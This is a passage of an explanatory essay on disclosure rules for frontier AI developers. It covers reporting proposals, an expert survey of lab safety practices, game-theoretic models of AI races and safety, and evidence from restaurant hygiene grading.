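# Public Reporting on Who Is Building Frontier AI and How Safely

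## What is to be disclosed, to whom, and why

Public reporting on frontier AI means disclosing which organisations build the most capable AI, what they invest, how capable their models have become, and what they do to keep those models from causing harm. The companies provide some of these facts in documents they choose or are required to publish. Outsiders gather the rest by measuring data centres, testing models, reading court records or hearing from employees.

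A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, though laws set their own thresholds for who counts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a contested bill on the safety of frontier models.

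### Three questions

People who call for "transparency" about AI may want to know who is building these systems and where, how far along the developers are, or how safely they work. Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered.

Suppose a fictional company, Brackwater, buys 100,000 AI chips and installs them in a new building in Texas. The chip seller's accounts, a planning permit and satellite photographs would show who owns the chips and where they are, but not how good Brackwater's models are. The company may have spent six months on a training run that failed, or it may be renting half the chips to a bank.

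Suppose Brackwater releases a model, and independent researchers find that it writes software better than anything else on the market. That finding mostly answers the second question, though the company may have a stronger model it hasn't released. It doesn't show whether anyone at Brackwater checked before the release if the model would help a customer break into a hospital's network. If Brackwater publishes a forty-page plan for handling dangerous capabilities, readers learn what the company promises, but not whether its staff keep those promises or whether they apply to any model it has so far.

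The answers still have to be read together. A filter that is strong enough for a model that writes poor malware is too weak for one that writes good malware, so nobody can judge Brackwater's safeguards without knowing what its model can do. Readers who care only about safety therefore also need some of the evidence on progress.

### From chips to release

A developer starts by buying or renting many thousands of specialised chips, along with the building and electricity needed to run them. Its engineers gather and filter huge amounts of text, computer code and images. In the main training run, which can last for months, the chips adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts the data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and is a common proxy for a project's scale.

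The model that comes out of this run can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In a second phase of training, the company rewards good answers, as judged by human raters and automatic checks, and teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Testers then examine what it can do, including whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In red teaming, people try to make it misbehave. Some developers also let outside organizations, called independent assessors, test their models or check their safety practices.

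Meanwhile, the company's staff may be using the model to write code and run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and it can begin well before a release or continue without one. The company can release the model through an app, through a paid connection for programmers (an API), or by letting anyone download the weights. It usually publishes a system card with the model, a report describing its tests, their results and its safeguards.

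Outsiders can normally see a developer's data centers and try its released models, but not see its training data, training runs, failed attempts or any test results it left out of the system card. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) recommends that companies also disclose what the models they use in-house can do, how staff use them, what safeguards surround them and who at the company is responsible for them. The paper focuses on these models because developers increasingly use highly capable ones to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

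### Who gets to read it

Public disclosure is information that anyone can read. Semi-public disclosure goes only to a limited group, such as a regulator, other developers or accredited assessors, sometimes with a public summary. Disclosure can fall at several points between full publication and a confidential filing, and who reads the information determines how people can act on it.

Suppose Brackwater's testers discover that its new model can find unknown flaws in banking software. If the company publishes everything, customers can reconsider their contracts, journalists can compare the finding with what the chief executive said last month, and academics can check the method. But a thief could also use the published method to find flaws to exploit. This is an information hazard, a risk created by the spread of true information. A redacted summary reduces the hazard because the public learns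 that the capability exists but not how to get the model to use it.

Independent assessors who see the full result can rerun the test and judge whether Brackwater measured properly, but they may not be free to tell the public everything they find. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models, must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. If Brackwater tells rival developers, they can look for the same ability in their own models and copy the safeguard. A government that receives a confidential filing can warn the banks, ask for more tests or take action against the company. It has the most power of any audience, but the public cannot easily tell whether it used that power.

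The timing of disclosure also matters. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a proposal built around a deal between the United States and China, separates three decisions: who sees algorithmic secrets, who gets live access to data centres, and how soon anyone hears of a training run.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes in detail who should receive which information. Two of its ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the lead author did the work there. Only governments would receive information about development: the design of current and upcoming training runs, the compute, the data, the training objectives, and the uses the developer expects. Information about risks and safeguards would go to governments, other developers and independent experts. This includes test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents,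 including near misses that caused no harm. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture. Developers would receive such reports only if they also contributed them, which gives them a reason to join and prevents free-riding. The paper acknowledges that the two categories are not always distinct, because a technique for making a model behave well may also make it a better product.

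This scheme does not include the general public among its recipients. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often put public disclosure first and keep restricted channels for particular purposes, because governments have limited resources and citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. The two positions are compatible in clear cases. It is safe to publish who inside Brackwater can veto a release, but not how to find flaws in banking software. In the harder cases between these, the choice depends on how far one trusts a regulator to act on information that only it has.

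Companies' safety frameworks tend to be vague about what they will disclose and to whom. These frameworks are published plans that set out which capabilities a company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve of them and gave seven companies 25% or less for their commitments to share information with peers and government. The low-scoring companies wrote that they "may" or "aim to" share something, or mentioned outsiders only as sources of advice.

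### The argument for reporting

The case for making developers report rests on three premises.

1. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does.
2. When developers get something wrong, much of the harm falls on other people.
3. Outsiders who have the information can catch some of the errors and correct them.

The conclusion that developers should report follows only with the further premise that the benefits of correcting the errors outweigh the drawbacks of disclosure. Most of the objections are to this premise.

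The first premise is true as a comparison. Bommasani and colleagues hold that frontier companies have the most information about what their models can do and what risks they carry, but that developers alone cannot fully understand such a new and complex technology. The researchers therefore want outside testers, who are more numerous and varied than any company's staff and have no commercial tie to it. Their motto, "trust but verify", means taking developers' expertise seriously and having someone independent check their claims.

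They support the second premise by comparing AI with seat belts. A driver who buckles up cuts much of her own risk, but nobody can similarly opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely. A customer who distrusts Brackwater can refuse to buy, but her bank still runs the software in which Brackwater's model found the flaws.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Kolt and colleagues set out three goals for reporting, each of which also describes a way information might lead to correction.

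One reason for disclosure is awareness of risk, since people who know how systems fail can prepare for the next failure. Existing records are incomplete. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database, set up by the Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports, but only of harms that deployed systems had already caused. It did not track near misses or risks that developers foresaw.

Another reason for disclosure is the incentive it gives developers. A company that learns of a capability or risk newly found elsewhere may revise its own safety framework. If developers must also report the results of their safety tests, and outsiders can verify them, a careless company stands out. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to produce a "race to the top", in which companies compete to show good practice because everyone can see departures from it.

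The last goal is to inform regulators, who cannot choose sensible objectives for a technology they do not understand. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their AI products. They suggest that timely reports could let national-security experts propose further tests when they learn of a new biological or cyber capability. Bommasani and colleagues add that governments also need this information when they buy AI and when they decide where to spend a small enforcement budget.

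These arguments concern what reporting could do. Kolt and colleagues wrote a proposal and did not measure whether any AI company behaved better after it began to report. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect, and rely on the history of tobacco and oil companies that hid their own research. Both papers also state conditions under which the third premise fails. A government has to be able to keep the information secure, understand it, act on it and stay impartial, and Kolt and colleagues think governments will need a lot of time and talent to do this.

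Bommasani and colleagues identify areas where developers are opaque and more openness would do some good: where the training data came from, how the company handles risk, how it protects the model's weights from theft, what it tested before release, and how people use the model afterwards. For outside tests, they want disclosure of how much time and access the testers had, who paid them, and what they were not allowed to say.

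### The Ball and Kokotajlo proposals

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, had disagreed over SB 1047. After the veto, they set out what they could agree on in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wrote that the largest companies now do most of the leading research and rarely publish it. A public that does not know what these companies are building might pass bad laws or fail to pass necessary ones. They also thought a company could conceivably build a system with world-changing capabilities almost entirely in secret.

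They made four proposals, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment. The first is that a developer should tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in the developer's own safety plan. The developer would not reveal how it achieved the capability. The government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement to keep the developer anonymous.

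The second proposal is that developers should publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow. Anthropic had already done so with its "constitution" and OpenAI with its "model spec". Such a document lets users tell a fault from an intended behaviour, and many readers will find mistakes faster than a few will. Ball and Kokotajlo gave most weight to the democratic reason that people deserve to know what principles guide systems that spread through their economy and government.

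Third, developers should publish their safety cases, which are reasoned explanations of why a model will pursue its intended goals or at least not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive parts, and no regulator would have to approve the document. The purpose of publishing it is to let scientists and the public evaluate the reasoning and offer feedback.

The fourth proposal is legal whistleblower protection for employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks. Ball and Kokotajlo would start from the wording in the last version of SB 1047.

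The proposals cover the three questions unevenly. One concerns progress, two concern safety, and none would make public who is building what and where. The anonymity option would withhold the company's name even when news of a breakthrough comes out. The first proposal also has a loophole, since a company with a vague safety plan would have few thresholds to announce. Whistleblower protection offers a check on the other proposals, because an employee may know that a published safety case is false.

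At least one developer has argued for similar rules. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues for required safety frameworks and system cards because policymakers could use them to decide whether further regulation is warranted. Its draft text would require companies to post the framework on a public website, publish a system card with each new model or substantial new capability, name an officer responsible for compliance, and keep old versions for at least five years. Anthropic already published both kinds of document, so the rule would have been a smaller burden for it than for a company that published neither.

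### What makes a practice "recognised"

Assessing whether a company works safely requires a standard for comparison. Recognised safety practices are measures that frontier developers should take according to expert surveys, joint commitments by companies or official codes. "Recognised" means only that people who should be well informed agree on the practice, which may not have been shown to work.

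*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) did more than any other survey to list what "AGI labs" should do, though it is now dated. AGI, artificial general intelligence, meant systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers ran the survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023 on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They invited 92 experts, of whom 51 replied. The survey had 50 statements about what labs should do, 30 compulsory and 20 optional. Respondents rated each statement they answered from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or said that they did not know.

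On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices each had the agreement of 50 of the 51 respondents (98%). The table lists three of these, followed by the statements most directly related to disclosure.

| AGI labs should... | Agreed | Mean score | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| assess risks before deploying a model | 98.0% | 1.90 | 51 |
| test for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 1.88 | 51 |
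| commission outside audits of models | 98.0% | 1.80 | 51 |
| report accidents and near misses to authorities and other labs | 96.1% | 1.72 | 51 |
| publish results of outside scrutiny | 89.5% | 1.42 | 38 |
| publish results of internal risk assessments | 86.5% | 1.43 | 37 |
| register large training runs with a state body | 78.4% | 1.06 | 51 |
| treat internal deployment like external deployment | 77.8% | 0.97 | 36 |
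| notify a state body before deployment | 72.5% | 0.90 | 51 |
| let other labs' researchers examine a model before deployment | 59.0% | 0.72 | 39 |
| notify other labs before deployment | 42.1% | 0.44 | 38 |

Nearly all the experts agreed that a lab should test its models, but they were somewhat less supportive of telling others in advance. Notifying other labs was the only one of the 50 practices that lacked majority support, although more respondents were neutral or unsure than disagreed. Internal deployment, on which Charnock and colleagues now want detailed disclosure, was also in the lower part of the list.

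Twenty-five respondents reported working at AGI labs, a category in which the researchers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Thirteen reported working in academia, 13 in think tanks or nonprofits, and none in government (respondents could choose more than one category). Lab staff agreed with the list more than the others did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society. They supported notifying a state body before deployment less than academics did, at 0.55 against 1.45, but with so few respondents that difference was not statistically significant.

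Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the experts, probably favoured people they knew, and took few from older safety-critical fields such as aviation. They also kept the statements abstract, and they suspect that this raised the scores. It is easy to agree that labs should commission audits when nobody has said how deep the audit goes, when it happens or who sees the result.

They described a simple path from practice to law, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators adopt the standards. Parts of the list have since moved some way along this path. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to give the federal government the results of red teaming, initially for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a later administration rescinded it.

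The EU's rules have proved more durable. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. The Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and a minimum standard that may shape expectations elsewhere. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since added reporting duties to American state law.

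In a statement reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations. With so few companies, anonymous reporting of the kind Ball and Kokotajlo suggested does little to hide a company's identity. Kolt and colleagues also propose anonymous reporting, but warn that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it describes.

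### Objections

Disclosure can reveal trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can share the rest with a government able to keep it secure.

It can help attackers, which is the reason for redaction and for warning the affected companies before describing a flaw in public.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to report test results may lead a company to test less, since any risks it records could be used against it in a lawsuit. They suggest legal safe harbours for companies that report in good faith.

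Companies may also produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer, which critics call "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues reply that publication at least lets journalists, researchers and officials hold a company to what it wrote.

Their more general answer is that the industry is immature and could become more open with almost no loss of secrecy or innovation. This argument is persuasive for facts that a company has on file and its rivals already know. It is weaker for unreleased models, because information about them is most valuable to everyone, including competitors. Another objection to disclosing this information is that a company may cut its own safety work short to stay ahead if it learns how close its rivals are.

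## Does knowing rivals' progress make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gives a mathematical version of the objection that a company will cut corners when it learns how close its rivals are. The paper models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and concludes that the danger grows the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Its formulas support a narrower claim, because they imply that full publicity is safer than partial secrecy in some races.

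### Racing by cutting corners

The model has n teams. Each team's capability is a single number that represents its talent, money and other resources, and is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Whatever precautions the other teams took, that AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

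A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model, gives the example of e = 0.4, where a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster.

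The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point will seldom put a team ahead of a rival. If they range from 0 to 0.5, one point is more than the largest possible gap in capability between two teams.

Armstrong and colleagues solve for a Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

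If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses the same safety level s and wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

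If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more precautions. A weak team knows it will win only if all the others are even weaker. Its precautions matter only in that unlikely case, so it has little to lose by dropping them. A strong team expects to win, so it has more reason to be careful.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. When the leader keeps safety at s, the runner-up gets a payoff of (1 − e)s by letting it win, so overtaking is worthwhile only if the runner-up can do it with a safety level above (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore set its own safety as high as Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If its lead is narrow, it has to give up most of its precautions.

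In the formulas below, x is the winner's capability, and safety never goes above 1.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own only | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

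Suppose Brackwater has a capability of 1.2 in a two-team race with e = 1 and µ = 2. If it knows only its own capability, it sets safety at 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.9, it cuts safety to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If it learns instead that the rival's capability is 0.2, it takes every precaution and the risk falls to zero. Publicity raises the risk in close races and lowers it in lopsided ones, so its overall effect depends on how often each occurs and how sharply the teams react.

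### When publicity beats private knowledge

Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these risks:

| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

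Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But a company will almost always know something about its own models, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns, and which of those is safer varies from row to row.

In the second row, the teams' capabilities are so close that neither chooses full safety. The winner's capability averages 0.33 and the gap between the teams averages 0.17. With private knowledge, the winner's safety is its capability divided by 1 + e, which averages 0.22. With public knowledge, it is the gap divided by e, which averages 0.33. Low enmity helps much more in the public case. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles safety for any given gap, but raises it by only a third for any given capability. A trailing team that doesn't much mind losing will not chase a leader it can see is ahead, but a team that can't see its rival's progress can't count on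 being safely ahead.

In the third row, enmity is still 0.5 but µ is 2, so capability counts for more, and private knowledge is safer again. Armstrong and colleagues explain that with private knowledge only weak teams take risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. With public knowledge, a close runner-up is enough to make the winner reckless. In a two-team race where µ is already large, doubling it cuts the danger under private knowledge to a quarter, but the danger under public knowledge only to about half.

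The last row is relevant to an industry with more than two leading developers. It has the same e and µ as the first row, which has only two teams, but the risk is at least 25 percentage points higher whatever the teams know, and private and public knowledge lead to nearly the same risk.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when µ and e are both low and keeping it secret when either is high, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The other option is to lower e, the enmity between teams. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, in which each firm commits to giving away part of any enormous profit from AI, so that winning is worth less. If the firms pledge half and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity in the first row falls from 1 to about 0.63, and the risk when capabilities are public falls from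 42% to 28%. They also find that firms rarely want to withdraw their support for the clause once they learn each other's capabilities.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. Their article, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is about two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with AI as one example. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

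exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the older one.

A state gains less by lowering its safety when luck plays a larger part in who wins. In a tied race, a state that lowers its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62% if decisiveness (m) is 5, but to 88% if m is 20. Risk therefore generally rises with decisiveness, whatever the states know.

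Publicity still makes states compete less when they find they are far apart and sacrifice more safety when they find they are close. The second effect weakens faster as decisiveness (m) falls, because states in a visibly close race had the most to gain from a small advantage. When knowledge is private, a weak state has to guess about its rival, so its behaviour changes more slowly. In the main example (µ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. At the crossover, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. The difference doesn't keep growing above 6, though. In the limit where the leader always wins, the older formulas put the risk at about 49% whether information is public or private.

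The reply to Armstrong and colleagues therefore depends on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in young fields, where researchers are still searching for something that works, and high when a technology improves on an existing one and everyone knows how resources turn into results. They concede that decisiveness is hard to measure. Beliefs about it also matter, because a state that thinks a small lead will be decisive will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

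Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with historical races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. The case shows that a boast rivals can't verify informs them less well than disclosure would. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. But by their own figures, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it had learned the truth, which leaves room for doubt.

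Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Soviet satellite Sputnik as their example of a close, public race. Its launch in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to give new priority to an American satellite programme that had fallen behind, and the first American satellite followed four months later. That is evidence of haste, but not much evidence about safety. Their contrasting example is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. They picked both cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't test it.

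In one extension of the model, the loser also tests or deploys its technology, so its precautions matter too. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and safety falls under all three information conditions. This extension fits AI better than the main model does because frontier developers that finish second still release their models.

### Restraint depends on being able to watch

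In these models, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real companies watch each other for years, so one that slows down can hope a rival will notice and do the same, although secrecy makes this harder.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other stops too. If stopping is immediately visible, the first firm to stop knows its rival will follow, so neither goes past a certain point. If a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, the one that stops first may lose ground for a long time before the other reacts. There can then be an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain.

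The result also complicates the case for transparency. Suppose each firm suspects that the other might never stop. With better monitoring, a firm loses less by continuing until it is certain the other has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only a larger improvement restores it. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

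*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a second paper by the same economists, models firms that can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. Both firms race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either can happen. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is an argument for disclosing what unreleased models can do, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is also the most dangerous information to disclose in a close race.

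The models disagree because they let firms respond to the information in different ways. In a one-off contest, learning that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to speed up. In a continuing relationship, it also lets each firm make its restraint depend on the other's. AI companies are in a continuing relationship, which favours Fudenberg and Koh, but only for disasters that would put the companies themselves out of business. If Brackwater's AI helps thieves rob banks, the banks and their customers bear most of the loss. Brackwater may then see its own risk as low, and these models predict racing when risk is low.

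### A race with volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival technology companies in a simplified race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and 340 finished. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round.

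In each round, players earned one unit each if both chose Safe and two each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

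These maximums greatly changed the payoff from choosing Unsafe. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose Unsafe against an opponent who always chose Safe earned an average of about 109 units in the 10% group but only 12 in the 90% group. Two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they were not. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk also failed to predict their choices. The researchers planned the analyses behind the other findings after seeing these results.

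The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In a simple model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In a fuller model, the figure was 1.9 for players whose own last choice had been Safe. Some of this may reflect pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks anyway. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the increase shrank to about a third and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

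The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). The result was not significant without an adjustment for players' first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship was reversed. The idea that a trailing competitor takes more risks has some support in theory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that it depends on the rivalry. If the states are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds off using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader.

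The experiment doesn't compare secrecy with publicity, because every player could see the opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas AI races are worrying because a setback could hurt other people. And a company, unlike a volunteer, has a board, lawyers, investors and thousands of employees, and makes these decisions over months with far more than £2 at stake. The results are modest evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, which is a reason to look for the same habit in companies, but they don't show how large the effect would be there.

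### Reports about safety are a different matter

Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh all ask what happens when competitors learn about each other's capability or progress. None of them compares races with and without published precautions. The objection that transparency speeds up racing therefore applies mainly to reports that reveal capability or progress. If Brackwater publishes who can veto a release, or an assessor confirms that it ran the tests it promised, its rivals learn almost nothing about how close the race is.

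Reports about safety might even make a race safer. In a public race where Brackwater leads by 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, Brackwater sets its safety at 0.2, and the expected payoffs are 0.2 for Brackwater and 0.1 for its rival. If both firms took every precaution, Brackwater would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. Both firms prefer that outcome, but they can't reach it through promises alone. Once Brackwater commits to full safety, its rival can cut its own safety to just under 0.9, overtake Brackwater, and get an expected payoff of almost 0.9. An agreement therefore needs someone to check precautions during the race and a way to respond if a firm cheats.

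The hard cases are reports that reveal both a model's risks and its developer's progress. If a test shows that Brackwater's model can find flaws in banking software, a regulator learns what safeguards are needed, and a competitor learns how far Brackwater has got. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities with other developers, and Ball and Kokotajlo propose announcing when a company first reaches a major new capability. Both proposals could encourage developers that are nearly level to speed up. Sending the details only to a government avoids this, but rivals then can't see whether anyone is holding back. The choice matters less for released models, because competitors can test those themselves.

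### Would companies disclose without a rule?

Emery-Xu and colleagues fix who knows what before the race in their model begins, and leave for later work the question of when a competitor would choose to reveal information. Economists have a well-known answer to that question for product quality. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that competition for a good reputation can force nearly all sellers to disclose, because buyers will assume the worst of any seller who stays quiet.

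In a simple example, four firms have safety scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20 on an agreed scale. Each wants the public to rate it as highly as possible. It can reveal its score or stay silent, but it can't lie. The public knows the four scores but not which firm has which, so it rates each silent firm at the average score of all the silent firms.

If four firms with scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20 all stay silent, the public rates each at the average, 50. The firms at 80 and 60 gain by revealing their scores. The remaining two then average 30, so the firm at 40 reveals its score too. The public can now work out that the last firm scores 20 whether or not it discloses, so every score becomes known without a law requiring disclosure.

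Now suppose a firm that discloses loses the equivalent of 15 points of reputation through staff time, legal exposure or secrets lost to competitors. The firm at 80 discloses, because it keeps 65, more than the 50 it would get by staying silent. The other three average 40, so the firm at 60 also discloses and keeps 45. The firm at 40 would keep only 25, less than the 30 it gets by saying nothing, so it stays silent, as does the firm at 20. The public rates both silent firms at 30, which is 10 points too high for one and 10 points too low for the other. It therefore lacks information about the two least safe firms, where it needs that information most.

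AI companies' situation differs from this story in ways that mostly favour silence. There is no agreed scale of AI safety on which a company could prove that it scores 60. A company can choose which tests to publish, and readers may not know which ones it left out. The public also can't be sure that a silent company has any results to reveal, because it may never have run the test. If readers excuse ignorance more readily than bad results, the company has a reason not to run it.

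The argument also works only if readers notice a firm's silence and infer that its safety is poor. If they keep assuming every silent firm scores 50, the firms at 40 and 20 will say nothing even when disclosure is free. The audience must reward safety, too. A customer choosing a model to write software may care mainly about how well it codes, and the people who would be harmed by an attack on a hospital may not be customers at all. If higher safety brings in no extra business, even the firm at 80 has little reason to pay for disclosure.

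## What disclosure rules did in other industries

Requiring firms to disclose what they would rather keep quiet doesn't guarantee that they will behave better. Governments have long made restaurants, factories and heart surgeons publish unflattering facts about themselves, and researchers have tried to measure the effects. Their findings can show how disclosure rules succeed or fail, but none come from AI companies, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

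### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but customers had not seen the results in restaurant windows. A month after the broadcast, the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their numerical score.

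In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with individual restaurants' quarterly revenue and hospital admissions across California. The county's 88 incorporated cities decided separately, and at different times, whether to make display compulsory, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had to show their card with restaurants that could choose.

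Restaurants' hygiene inspection scores rose by 4.4 points (5.3%) where displaying grade cards was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. Before the cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants graded A and 0.7% at those graded B, and fell by about 1% at those graded C.

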